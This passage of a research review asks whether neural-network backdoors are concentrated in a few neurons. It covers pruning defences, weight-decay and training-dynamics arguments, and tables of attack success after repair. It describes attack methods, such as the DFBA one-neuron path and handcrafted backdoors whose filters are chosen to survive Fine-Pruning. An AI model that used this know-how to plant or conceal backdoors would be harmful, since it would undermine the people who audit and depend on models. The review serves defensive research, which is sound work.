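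A defender who has only the finished network and some clean images can use the batch normalization layers, which store the mean and variance of each channel from training. If the training data contained triggers, these records describe the mixture. Suppose that a channel has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on clean images, and that the trigger shifts its output by 5. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the stored mean is 0.5 and the stored variance is $1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 5^2 = 3.25$. The defender runs the clean images, gets 0 and 1, and notices the mismatch. For a channel that ignores the trigger, the stored and measured values agree. Zheng and colleagues summarise the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

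$$\log\frac{\sigma_{\text{BN}}}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \mu_{\text{BN}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{BN}}^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

Here $\mu_{\text{BN}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{BN}}$ come from the stored records. The formula gives about 0.28 for the example channel and zero for a channel with no mismatch.

The team tested both methods on seven attacks against ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training data poisoned. Attack success fell from 93–100% to below 9% in every case, and clean accuracy never dropped by as much as one percentage point. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, both methods brought six of the seven attacks below 2%. The exception, which used a trigger resembling reflections in a window, still succeeded on 17% of triggered images with one method and 24% with the other.

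These results also limit how many neurons could be involved. On CIFAR-10, the methods removed only neurons whose scores were more than three standard deviations from their layer's average in the suspicious direction. By Cantelli's inequality, at most a tenth of any set of numbers can be that far from the average on one side, so neither method could have removed more than a tenth of each layer, and the real number may have been much smaller. On Tiny-ImageNet, the cutoff was four standard deviations, which lowers the limit to one seventeenth.

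One of the CIFAR-10 attacks shows again why a failed repair is poor evidence that a backdoor is spread out. Its trigger made the model label each image as the class after its true one. After Zheng and colleagues applied Adversarial Neuron Pruning, 86.22% of triggered images still received the attacker's label. Pruning the neurons identified by the comparison with batch normalization records reduced that to 0.72%.

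Zheng and colleagues assume some localization. They define a backdoor neuron as one whose removal alone makes the network label noticeably more triggered images correctly, and they assume that every backdoored network has at least one. A fully redundant backdoor could have none, because it survives the loss of any single neuron. The successful repairs make the assumption plausible for the tested networks but don't justify it for others.

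### Neurons that the normal task also uses

Even in these networks, backdoor neurons and clean neurons aren't perfectly separated. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) removed one filter at a time from ResNet18 networks with six different backdoors. They measured how much each removal increased the loss, the error score that training reduces, on clean images and on triggered images. For triggered images, they counted the attacker's label as correct, so a higher loss on them meant a weaker backdoor.

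Some filters affected only one of the two tasks, and some hardly affected either. But removing others increased both losses, which means that they helped with both normal classification and the backdoor. Li and colleagues call these hybrid filters. A defender who keeps them to preserve clean accuracy may leave part of the backdoor in place.

This overlap is consistent with the small drops in accuracy that accompany many successful repairs. It would make the backdoor hard to separate from the network's normal function only if the hybrid filters were essential to the backdoor and removing them substantially reduced accuracy. Removing filters one at a time can't show whether both conditions hold, because a defender may be able to stop the backdoor by removing other filters instead. The repairs that lower accuracy by less than a point suggest that this is often possible.

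### Which claims the experiments support

Of the four possible meanings of "concentrated", necessity and separability have the best support. Several methods that search for different traces have disabled backdoors by removing a minority of neurons, usually with little loss of clean accuracy. TAC and the two-peaked distributions also support selectivity well, at least in the sense that some neurons respond to the trigger far more than most. None of the removals tests sufficiency, because switching a neuron off doesn't show what switching it on without the trigger would do.

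This evidence applies mainly to convolutional image classifiers, especially ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% to 10% of the training data poisoned. "Few" here means up to about a twentieth of the network's channels in Wu and Wang's experiments, and at most a tenth of any layer in those of Zheng and colleagues. The result from the fully connected digit network is a reason not to assume the same of other designs. The poisoning rates are also far higher than those that worked in the language models of Souly and colleagues, where 250 documents were enough. A trigger that appears in a tenth of the training data strongly influences the weights, and these experiments can't show whether a much rarer trigger would be concentrated in equally few neurons.

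## Does training favour few neurons?

Pruning experiments show that many backdoors depend on a small share of a network's neurons, but not why. One possibility is that ordinary training tends to produce compact backdoors. Hughes and colleagues propose that pretraining a language model on varied text teaches general skills along many redundant pathways, while a backdoor comes from a narrow training signal and so should form a small circuit. Their pruning results fit this idea for the refusal backdoor but not for the sentiment backdoor.

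The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The trigger is a simple feature that predicts the attacker's label perfectly, so training picks it up easily.
2. Training penalizes errors on clean inputs, so the network detects the trigger with neurons that clean inputs don't use.
3. A high attack success rate requires a strong signal, so whatever detects the trigger gets large weights.
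4. Therefore, a few strong, separate detectors form.

Each premise is at least partly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because forty neurons can together produce a signal as strong as one neuron's.

### The trigger is simple and predictive

In the CIFAR-10 example, all 2,500 patched images have the label "bird", so the patch predicts that label more reliably than any wing or beak. Networks learn such features quickly. Xu and colleagues describe a defence, anti-backdoor learning, that relies on this speed. The loss falls much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones, so the defence treats examples with unusually low loss as probably poisoned.

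Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning with Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that poisoning also affects which channels look important early in training. Starting from the same random seed, they selected channels to keep early in training, once with clean data and once with poisoned data. When they kept 30% of ResNet18's channels, the two selections agreed on whether to keep or drop 58% to 62% of the channels. Two random selections of that size would agree on 58%. But they didn't try a harmless change to the data, which might have altered the selection just as much.

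A network can also learn a feature early without storing it in few neurons. According to *Representation biases* (2025), networks tend to learn simple features first and give them more prominence in their activations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes an experiment that fitted a regression to predict a feature from the units' activations, then checked whether a few units had most of the weight. The weight was concentrated in fewer units for hard features than for simple ones, even when the network learned the hard feature first. These features weren't backdoor triggers, but the result suggests that a simple trigger could involve more neurons than a complex one.

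Some triggers combine several features. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, trained a CIFAR-10 network whose backdoor responds only when an image contains both a yellow triangle and a red square. The ABS scanner, which looks for a single neuron that can produce the payload, failed to detect the backdoor.

### Clean inputs must still work

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a model small enough to solve exactly. The clean data form two classes with Gaussian noise. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of one class, shifts those points in a trigger direction and gives them the other class's label. The classifier is a single neuron,

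$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c,$$

where $w$ is an ordinary linear classifier, $u$ is a direction that the neuron can learn to detect, $\beta$ sets how strongly it responds and $c$ is a constant. On clean data, the best value of $\beta$ is zero. When $u$ matches the trigger and the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, poisoning changes it to approximately

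$$\beta \approx -\pi\, \frac{1+2S^2}{2(1+S^2)}\, A^2,$$

where $S$ measures how well separated the classes are and $A$ is the size of the trigger, both relative to the noise. So poisoning creates a trigger detector that the clean model doesn't have. For a given trigger, a tenth as much poison makes the detector's coefficient about a tenth as large.

Clean accuracy changes only in proportion to $\pi^2$, because the first-order effects on the two clean classes cancel. The same is true when Seddik and Seddik fix $\beta$ at zero, which leaves a linear classifier with no separate trigger detector. So in this model, preserving clean accuracy doesn't require a separate detector. Since the model has only one neuron, it can't show how many detectors would form in a larger network.

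Protecting clean inputs can even be a reason to use more neurons. Suppose a neuron's activation rises by 4 when the trigger appears and varies across clean images with a standard deviation of 1. If 16 such neurons vary independently, their average also rises by 4, but its standard deviation on clean images is only 0.25, so the larger group disturbs clean inputs less. Real neurons don't vary independently, so the benefit would be smaller.

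*TrojanZoo* (2020), a comparison of attacks and defences, provides some evidence for the premise about separation. It found that clean and triggered inputs tend to activate more distinct sets of neurons in backdoored networks than in clean ones, and that greater separation was associated with more effective attacks. But the degree of separation also depends on how the network was trained. Veldanda and Garg showed this with the sunglasses backdoor, whose success rate Liu and colleagues had reduced to 0% by pruning. They searched over training settings, including the learning rate, batch size, initial weights and optimizer, and found that with some settings, clean images also activated the backdoor neurons. After Fine-Pruning, their sunglasses backdoor still worked on 95.97% of triggered images.

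Veldanda and Garg's study is the closest thing to a direct test of whether training choices affect localization. However, they didn't identify which setting made the difference or search for the smallest set of neurons that would stop the backdoor, so the backdoor may still have been concentrated in a few neurons.

### Strong signals and weight decay

*Poison as a Cure* (2019) gives a simple argument for why a trigger neuron would have a large weight. It considers a classifier with two neurons for ordinary features and one for the trigger. The trigger neuron has to outweigh the other two on poisoned examples, so it needs a much larger weight. But this model assumes a single trigger neuron, so it can't explain why a trigger would end up in one neuron instead of several.

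A stronger trigger doesn't always produce a more effective backdoor. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) shows that attack success in regularized linear classifiers peaks at a finite trigger strength, and reports the same pattern in ResNet-18. If the trigger is very strong, the loss on poisoned examples is already low and nearly flat, so training presumably does less to strengthen the response.

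Whether large weights lead to few neurons depends partly on weight decay, a common part of training that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Suppose that the trigger has to raise the score for "bird" by 4, that it gives each detecting neuron an activation of 1, and that the penalty covers only outgoing weights. One neuron needs an outgoing weight of 4, whose square is 16. Four neurons need a weight of 1 each, and the squares add up to 4. For a signal of $c$ split equally between $k$ neurons, the sum is $k(c/k)^2 = c^2/k$, so the penalty is smaller when more neurons share the signal.

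Weight decay normally covers incoming weights too. If a neuron has incoming weight $a$ and outgoing weight $v$, it contributes $av$. Since

$$a^2 + v^2 = (a-v)^2 + 2av,$$

the cheapest way to contribute a given amount is to make the two weights equal. One neuron can supply 4 with weights of 2 and 2, at a cost of 8. Four neurons can each supply 1 with weights of 1 and 1, at a cost of 2 each, which is again 8. The same reasoning applies to neurons with many weights. The lowest penalty for a layer with incoming weights $w_j$ and outgoing weights $v_j$ is

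$$2\sum_j \lVert w_j\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert.$$

If all the neurons detect the same pattern and their contributions add up to $c$, the sum is $2c$ regardless of how many neurons there are or how much each contributes.

Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023) set out the neural balance theorem in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*. In any network that minimizes the loss plus weight decay, the incoming and outgoing weight vectors of each ReLU neuron (one that sets negative values to zero) have the same length. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) gives a short proof. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so the best network must use the number that minimizes the weight decay penalty.

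This penalty doesn't favour one neuron over several copies of it, although researchers often say that it favours sparse networks, in which many neurons have zero weights. It does favour neurons that closely match the trigger. A neuron whose incoming weights are at 60 degrees to the trigger gets only half the activation of one aligned with it, so the penalty for supplying the same signal is 16 instead of 8.

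The penalty also favours neurons that affect every label the trigger has to change. Suppose the trigger has to raise "bird" by 4 and lower "truck" by 3. One neuron can do both with outgoing weights of length 5 (if its incoming weights have length 1), which gives a minimum penalty of 10. If one neuron raises "bird" and another lowers "truck", their minimum penalties are 8 and 6, or 14 in total. Shenouda and colleagues call this neuron sharing. But four neurons that each make a quarter of both changes also have a minimum total penalty of 10.

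The theoretical limit on the number of neurons is too loose to show that training favours few of them. For a network with one hidden layer, Shenouda and colleagues prove that some optimal solution uses no more neurons than the square of the number of training examples, which is 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10. They derive tighter limits for data with a simple structure, but *PathProx* (2022) notes that ordinary gradient descent with weight decay seldom finds the sparse solutions.

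### Why depth might break the tie

In a deeper network, the penalty can favour one path over several. *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) analyses networks made of parallel subnetworks that don't exchange signals until the end. In the simplest version, each path is a chain of $L$ weights, and $k$ paths each supply $c/k$. The cheapest arrangement gives every weight the value $(c/k)^{1/L}$, so the total cost is

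$$kL\left(\frac{c}{k}\right)^{2/L} = L\,c^{2/L}\,k^{1-2/L}.$$

For a signal of 4, this gives:

| Penalized weights in each path | Cost of one path | Cost of four separate paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 |

When each path has more than two weights, concentrating the signal in fewer paths reduces the sum of squared weights. This advantage disappears in ordinary networks, because each neuron connects to many neurons in the next layer. For example, suppose a network with four layers of weights has four neurons in each of its three hidden layers, and every neuron feeds all four neurons in the next hidden layer. The first and last layers then need four weights each, of about 0.71, and the two middle layers need 16 weights each, of about 0.35. The signal is still 4, and the squared weights sum to 8, the same as for a single path.

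So weight decay doesn't generally favour few neurons, even in a deep network. The calculation doesn't apply directly to ResNet-18, because batch normalization cancels changes in the overall size of a channel's incoming weights.

### Growth from small initial weights

If several arrangements have the same penalty, the starting weights determine which one training reaches. Weights usually start small and random, and some neurons happen to match the trigger better than others. A neuron with larger incoming weights has more influence on the output, so its outgoing weight grows faster, which in turn makes its incoming weights grow faster. The weights therefore grow roughly exponentially, and the gap between the better-matched neurons and the rest widens.

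Suppose two neurons start with weights of equal size and keep their initial directions. Let $s$ be the cosine of the angle between a neuron's incoming weights and the trigger. The product of its incoming and outgoing weights then grows by a factor of $e^{2sG}$, where $G$ is the accumulated push from training. If $s$ is 0.8 for one neuron and 0.4 for the other, the first product grows 10,000-fold in the time the second grows 100-fold. If both products start at 0.0001, they reach 1 and 0.01, so almost all the signal comes from the first neuron. If both start at 0.25, the second has reached 0.5 when the first reaches 1, so the signal is much less concentrated.

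However, neurons don't have to keep their initial directions. The same training signal that makes their weights grow also turns them towards the trigger. If we let both neurons turn, their outgoing weights approach

$$v \approx \frac{1+s}{2}\,v_0\,e^{G},$$

where $v_0$ is the initial weight. Both now grow at the same rate, and the better-matched neuron keeps only a modest head start. The second neuron's product ends up at $(1.4/1.8)^2$, or about 60%, of the first's. Instead of one detector, we get two.

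Studies of two-layer ReLU networks describe this kind of turning, called early alignment. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) reports that when the initial weights are small enough, neurons change direction considerably while their size hardly changes, until most of them point in one of a few directions. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) illustrates this with 50 neurons and a small two-dimensional dataset. The neurons initially pointed in many directions, then either lined up with one of the two classes or stopped responding to the data. The aligned neurons grew and the loss fell sharply only after that.

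These studies didn't involve backdoors, but they suggest that training could produce a group of neurons that all detect the trigger. The backdoor would then occupy one direction but many neurons. This prediction may not hold for practical networks, since extending the theory beyond two layers remains "widely open", according to *Compressive Sensing* (2026).

With large initial weights, a network can instead learn while its internal features hardly change, which researchers call lazy training. Seddik and Seddik compared lazy training with feature learning on synthetic data and three image datasets. A weaker trigger was enough to reach the same attack success rate in networks that learned new features. In their theory, cutting the poisoned share of the training data by a factor of 100 requires a trigger 10 times as strong under lazy training, but only about 3.2 times as strong with feature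 learning. This supports the idea that training builds a trigger detector, but they didn't measure how many neurons the detector used.

### Width and dropout

A wider network has more spare neurons to dedicate to the trigger, but also more neurons that can learn to respond to it. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), wider networks had more neurons that responded to only one feature, though the share of such neurons was highest when there were as many neurons as features. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes how random initial weights can lead one neuron to take on several features even when there are enough neurons to separate them.

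Backdoor studies that vary network size mostly measure attack success. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) found that larger models were easier to poison and gave more consistent results. Hughes and colleagues found no clear pattern in language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their strongest sentiment backdoor worked 83% of the time in the smallest model and 8% in the largest, while the refusal backdoor was most successful in an 8-billion-parameter model. But the models came from different families, so size wasn't the only difference. Yin and colleagues removed 70% of ResNet18's channels early and then trained it on poisoned data. The patch attack succeeded 97.22% of the time, compared with 97.28% in the full network. The backdoor didn't need the full width, but this doesn't show how many of the remaining channels it used.

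Dropout should favour spreading a signal across several neurons. At each training step, it switches off a random selection of neurons and scales up the rest to compensate. Suppose it switches off each neuron with probability one half and doubles those that remain. If one neuron carries a signal of 4, the output is either 0 or 8, with a variance of 16. If four neurons carry 1 each, the average output is still 4, but the variance is only 4. With a squared-error loss, this variance adds to the expected loss, so the expected loss is lower when several neurons share the signal.

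Apparently nobody has tested this by training backdoored networks with different amounts of dropout and counting the neurons that each backdoor needs. *PSBD* (2024) instead applied dropout to networks that were already trained. Predictions often changed on clean images but tended to stay the same on triggered ones. The backdoor may have been redundant, but the attacker's label could also have persisted even if dropout disabled the neurons that detect the trigger. *PSBD* suggests that losing features can push a network towards a favoured label, and with enough dropout, the network's internal features for clean and triggered images became almost identical.

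### How far the argument goes

The theory best supports a tendency for training to favour few directions. This leads to few neurons only if some neurons start with a large advantage or the architecture favours separate paths, and neither is a general feature of training. The argument from training therefore doesn't establish even the moderate claim that ordinary training localizes backdoors unless someone prevents it.

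The claim that the usual attacks produce localized backdoors therefore still rests on the pruning experiments. To test whether training explains their results, researchers could poison the same dataset in the same way each time and vary the initial weights, width, dropout and weight decay one at a time. They could then use the known trigger to search each network for the smallest set of neurons whose removal disables the backdoor. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

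## How the method of insertion changes where a backdoor sits

Nobody seems to have varied the training and counted the neurons each backdoor uses, but researchers have inserted backdoors in many ways and tried to remove them with the same tools. Comparing the results gives some idea of whether a backdoor's location depends on the trigger, the labels or the attacker's choices.

### Backdoors written into the weights

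*Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes DFBA, an attack that creates one of the most localized backdoors by editing a trained classifier, without any data or further training. It picks one neuron in every layer except the last (one filter, in a convolutional layer) and turns them into a path from the trigger to the attacker's label.

The first neuron is a switch. The attack sets its weights to zero for every pixel outside the patch, so the rest of the image can't affect it. It then designs the patch to suit the neuron. Each pixel in the patch gets its highest possible value if the neuron's weight there is positive and its lowest if the weight is negative. Finally, the attack sets the bias so that the patch produces a small output $\lambda$. For any image $x$, the neuron's output is then

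$$s_1(x) = \max\Big(0,\ \lambda - \sum_{n \in \Gamma} \lvert w_n (x_n - \delta_n) \rvert\Big),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the set of pixels in the patch, $\delta_n$ is the patch's value at pixel $n$ and $w_n$ is the neuron's weight there. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.1 and that the patch covers nine greyscale pixels, each with a weight of 1 or −1. An image that differs from the patch by 0.01 at every pixel produces an output of 0.01. If it differs by 0.02 at every pixel, the output is zero. Ordinary images almost never come that close.

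Each later neuron on the path takes input only from the one before it and multiplies the signal by a constant $\gamma$. The last one adds to the target label's score and subtracts from all the others. If $\gamma$ is 10 and the network has four layers, the three neurons on the path output 0.1, 1 and 10, so the target label's score rises by 100 and every other score falls by 100.

Cao and colleagues prove that when an image leaves the switch off, the edited network gives the same output as a copy with the path deleted. They use this theorem to argue that the attack does little harm to clean accuracy, but it also shows that the backdoor is localized, because deleting one neuron per layer removes it without changing the output on clean images. Inserting the backdoor does reduce accuracy somewhat, because it overwrites neurons that contributed to the original network's predictions. On ResNet-18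 trained on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 92.16% to 91.33%, and every triggered image received the attacker's label.

Cao and colleagues nevertheless claim that state-of-the-art defences can't remove the backdoor. As part of their argument, they also prove that retraining on clean images doesn't change the path's weights if none of those images activates the path. But Fine-Pruning first removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, so this inactivity makes the path vulnerable to pruning.

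The experimental results conflict. Cao and colleagues report that DFBA bypasses six defences, including Fine-Pruning and channel Lipschitz pruning. When Xu and colleagues attacked ResNet18 with DFBA, Fine-Pruning reduced its success rate from 100% to 0.03%, and three other pruning methods brought it below 10%. Cao and colleagues ran their Fine-Pruning comparison on handwritten digits, which may explain some of the difference. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary retraining also reduced the success rate, to 10.10%, although two more elaborate retraining methods left it at 100%. Because ordinary retraining weakened the backdoor, the assumptions behind the proof probably didn't hold in that network.

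The subnet replacement attack overwrites a larger part of the network. The attacker trains a narrow trigger detector and writes its weights over a narrow strip of the victim's network. The separate detector that Gu and colleagues considered needs extra neurons, but this one overwrites neurons that the network can spare.

Hong and colleagues edit weights by hand and choose them more carefully. In the first convolutional layer, they typically replace one to three filters with copies of the trigger pattern. They then measure how this changes the next layer's input, use the difference as a new pattern, and repeat this up to the last convolutional layer. In each fully connected layer, they change 3% to 10% of the neurons, choosing those whose activations differ most between clean and triggered images. They increase these neurons' weights until the two sets of activations overlap by less than 1%.

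This backdoor occupies a minority of the fully connected neurons, but Fine-Pruning doesn't remove it. Hong and colleagues let the defender prune until clean accuracy fell by 5%, and the attack still succeeded at least 81% of the time. When inserting the backdoor, they avoided filters with low activation on clean inputs. They also tested the edited filters against pruning and switched to different ones if pruning removed any.

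The backdoor survived because of which units it used, and it may not have needed many. An inspector with a list of the edited units could probably remove them without losing much accuracy. Hong and colleagues only considered units that they could switch off one at a time with little or no loss of accuracy, although switching them all off together might reduce accuracy more.

In all three attacks, the backdoor is where the attacker put it. An attacker who can write one strong path into a network could write many weak ones instead, so we can't infer from these cases where training would put a backdoor.

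### Twelve attacks and four pruning methods

We can learn more about training by comparing attacks in which the training run determines which neurons carry the backdoor. Xu and colleagues provide the broadest comparison, using ResNet18 and CIFAR-10 for every attack and poisoning 5% of the training data by default. Three of their four pruning methods were discussed earlier (Fine-Pruning, Adversarial Neuron Pruning and channel Lipschitz pruning). The fourth, reconstructive neuron pruning, makes the network unlearn clean images and then recover, which exposes neurons that aren't needed for the normal task.

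The table gives the attack success rate after each repair. Before the repairs, every attack succeeded at least 90% of the time.

| Attack | Trigger or method | Fine-Pruning | Adversarial | Lipschitz | Reconstructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small visible patch | 71.71% | 1.06% | 49.02% | 13.82% |
| Blend | Noise mixed into the whole image | 99.99% | 0.33% | 0.54% | 57.98% |
| WaNet | Slight warp of the image | 4.60% | 0.49% | 2.12% | 3.17% |
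| IAD | Different pattern for each image | 1.22% | 0.71% | 0.74% | 0.42% |
| Bpp | Coarser pixel values | 18.89% | 2.97% | 1.89% | 5.79% |
| AdvDoor | Faint pattern that already misleads clean networks | 98.69% | 28.83% | 6.13% | 44.60% |
| LC | Correctly labelled images, made hard to recognise | 93.57% | 24.43% | 0.38% | 33.60% |
| Narcissus | Correctly labelled images, with a pattern based on the target class | 96.54% | 49.18% | 97.82% | 94.59% |
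| Adap-blend | Picture mixed into the image, sometimes with the correct label | 95.50% | 67.73% | 99.62% | 1.56% |
| SSDT | Varying pattern that works only on chosen classes | 0.80% | 0.60% | 1.20% | 3.30% |
| DFST | Training that discourages simple trigger features | 93.84% | 3.72% | 3.53% | 12.68% |
| DFBA | One-neuron path written into the weights | 0.03% | 9.55% | 9.57% | 0.90% |

To find out whether a backdoor is localized, we should look at the best result in each row, provided the network stays accurate. An average across the four methods is useful to a defender who doesn't know which method to choose. Narcissus has the highest average, 84.5%, followed by Adap-blend at 66.1%.

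The attacks in the last three rows give the attacker more control than plain poisoning does. DFST and SSDT both change the training procedure to evade defences. SSDT adds loss terms that make triggered and clean images produce similar internal features in the network, yet all four methods reduced its success rate to 3.30% or less. DFST stops the network from relying on simple trigger features, but two methods still reduced its success rate below 4%. So a backdoor can still depend on a removable set of neurons even when its trigger is complicated or hidden in one representation.

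### Why a fainter trigger can leave a stronger trace

On CIFAR-10, backdoors with invisible triggers were easier to find inside the network than those with visible ones. People can see the BadNets patch and the Blend pattern but would probably miss the changes made by WaNet and Bpp. After pruning, BadNets and Blend kept average success rates of 34% and 40%, compared with 2.6% for WaNet, 0.8% for IAD and 7.4% for Bpp.

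Xu and colleagues suggest that an attack that changes the pixels less needs more influential features inside the network. We can make this more precise by calculating how much the network has to magnify the change. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the payload requires a shift of 10 in the network's final scores. A 3×3 colour patch contains 27 values. Changing each by 1 moves the image by a distance of $\sqrt{27} \approx 5.2$, so the network has to magnify the change by a factor of about 1.9. A faint trigger that changes all 3,072 values in the image by 0.03 moves it by only $0.03 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.7$, so the factor is about 6.

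If training has to create most of this extra magnification, it may leave channels with unusually large weights or strong responses, which several pruning methods target. But the calculation applies to the whole network and doesn't show how many channels contribute to the magnification.

A clean network already magnifies some faint triggers. The AdvDoor trigger, for example, is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels calculated to push an ordinary network towards a chosen label, so poisoning only has to strengthen an existing response. The Narcissus pattern similarly uses features of the target class. Both attacks kept much higher success rates than WaNet, which suggests that a trigger's visibility matters less than whether the network already responds to it in the way the attacker wants.

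An experiment by Xu and colleagues fits this explanation. They used clean images to divide the features entering the final layer into two parts, one that supports the correct label and one that works against it. They treated a high loss on the second part as a sign of prominent backdoor features. By this measure, backdoor features were prominent in WaNet, IAD and Bpp, and less so in AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-blend.

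However, these attacks differ in more than their triggers. WaNet, IAD and Bpp assume an attacker who controls the training process, whereas BadNets and Blend only require poisoned data. The conspicuous neurons could therefore come from the attackers' training procedures. A fairer comparison would insert a patch trigger and a warping trigger with the same procedure.

The pattern also failed to hold on a larger task. With InceptionNeXt and images from 200 classes, channel Lipschitz pruning left WaNet with a success rate of 99.78%, compared with 64.86% for the patch and 23.38% for Blend. FT-SAM, the repair that retrains a network while reducing unusually large weights, cut WaNet's rate to 0.66%, so a different method could remove the backdoor. The warp may have involved few neurons that the Lipschitz bound failed to pick out, or many neurons that retraining could adjust together. Either way,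 we can't conclude that invisible triggers always leave conspicuous channels.

### Poisoned images with correct labels

In most of the attacks above, the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned images, but in a clean-label attack the images keep their original labels. If the target is "bird", the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures of birds and hopes that the network will later classify a truck with the trigger as a bird. Poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10 this way means altering 2,500 of its 5,000 training pictures of birds.

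Such a backdoor could plausibly overlap with the normal task. When a truck is relabelled "bird", the network can fit the label only by using something other than the truck's appearance. A picture of a bird already has plenty of ordinary features that predict the label, so a separate trigger detector is less necessary.

*Temporal Poisoning* makes a stronger version of this argument about spiking networks. These networks can process recordings from event cameras, which log each change in a pixel's brightness and the time it happened. The attack changes only the times. In one version, it squeezes a whole recording into one of the 16 time steps that the network processes, without changing the number of events at each pixel. Altering 59 correctly labelled recordings of handwritten digits was enough for a 100% attack success rate.

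Pruning the least active neurons in one late layer had no effect on the backdoor in three of the study's six combinations of network and dataset. In the other three, the backdoor's average success rate fell by 12, 25 and 28 percentage points, but the results varied so much between training runs that these reductions may be unreliable.

*Temporal Poisoning* attributes the failure to entanglement. Its reasoning is that a clean-label attacker never edits the weights directly, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons already used for the normal task. The conclusion could be correct, but this argument doesn't support it, because an attacker who changes the labels doesn't edit the weights directly either, and pruning often removes those backdoors. The study also didn't measure how much the backdoor and the normal task shared neurons.

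In the same study, the layer contained a clear trace of the trigger. Spectral Signatures, a method for finding poisoned training examples, finds the direction in which a layer's activations vary most and measures each example along it. In the convolutional network trained on digits, this separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones perfectly, yet pruning the same layer had no effect on the backdoor. A weak signal therefore doesn't explain why pruning failed. The signal could have been spread over many of the layer's 2,048 neurons or concentrated in a few active ones.

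The timing of the attack may also matter. In these experiments, each network learned its task from clean data before it received any poisoned examples. By then, it had a full set of useful features, which could make it easier to adapt existing neurons than to form new ones. The study didn't compare this with poisoning from the start, so its results can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the timing.

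The table from Xu and colleagues is further evidence that correct labels alone don't protect a backdoor from pruning. LC and Narcissus both keep the correct labels, but channel Lipschitz pruning reduced LC's attack success rate to 0.38%, with a loss of about three points of clean accuracy, and left Narcissus's at 97.82%.

A likely reason is that the network learns the two triggers differently. LC alters the poisoned images so that their ordinary features are hard to recognise, so the network has to rely on the trigger, almost as if the label were wrong. Narcissus uses a pattern that already resembles evidence for the target class, so training can strengthen features that the network needs anyway. If this is correct, removing the neurons that respond to the Narcissus trigger would also damage the network's ability to recognise the target class.

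Narcissus is also hard to prune on other tasks. After channel Lipschitz pruning, it still succeeded 97.60% of the time on traffic signs and 86.37% on the 200-class dataset, so it is still the best candidate among these attacks for a backdoor that ordinary training doesn't localize. On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM reduced its success rate to 23.98% while lowering clean accuracy by less than two points, so the network can lose most of the backdoor and still do its normal task well. But FT-SAM can change every neuron, so this result doesn't show that the backdoor sits in a small set of neurons that could be removed.

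Adap-blend mixes a picture into the image and differs from an ordinary Blend attack in three ways:

- Some poisoned training images keep their correct labels, which weakens the link between the trigger and the target.
- The training images contain varied versions of the trigger, so the network may learn several partial detectors.
- The attacker uses a stronger trigger after training than during it.

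The third change could make pruning harder even if the backdoor used the same neurons. Suppose the payload requires a signal of 5, the training triggers supply 6, and the stronger trigger supplies 12. The stronger trigger still works after a defender removes half the signal.

As noted in the discussion of separability, one method did stop Adap-blend but lowered clean accuracy by 14 points, which suggests that the backdoor shares units with the normal task. A retraining method that shifts the network's internal features reduced the attack's success rate to 1.19% and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points. So the network can stay accurate without the backdoor, even if it needs the units involved. Retraining can change what a shared unit does, while pruning can only keep or remove it.

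### Why surviving Fine-Pruning doesn't prove spread

Results from a single repair method can be misleading. The Blend attack still succeeded on 99.99% of triggered images after Fine-Pruning, but Adversarial Neuron Pruning reduced its success rate to 0.33% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The pruning stage of Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are dormant on clean images. A backdoor can survive it as easily in a single neuron that is active on those images as in a thousand neurons that each contribute a little. Survival therefore shows only that the backdoor doesn't depend entirely on the most dormant neurons of the pruned layer.

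When Fine-Pruning works, the reason is ambiguous too, because the method also retrains the network. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, Fine-Pruning reduced the success rates of five attacks (WaNet, IAD, Bpp, SSDT and DFBA) to below 20%. Retraining on clean images without any pruning reduced all five to about 10% or less. Fine-Pruning's success against these attacks is therefore weak evidence that dormant neurons carried the backdoors.

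Retraining alone cut DFST's success rate to 2.07%, but Fine-Pruning, which includes retraining, left the rate at 93.84%. The two methods used different settings and different amounts of clean data, and these differences evidently mattered more than the pruning.

Several older attacks are considered resistant to pruning because of this test. Liu and colleagues designed their pruning-aware attack to avoid dormant neurons. The sunglasses backdoor that Veldanda and Garg trained with different settings survived Fine-Pruning, as did the handcrafted backdoors of Hong and colleagues. These results are good evidence that a backdoor doesn't have to use dormant neurons, but not that it needs many neurons. Hong and colleagues, for example, built their attack around a chosen minority of them.

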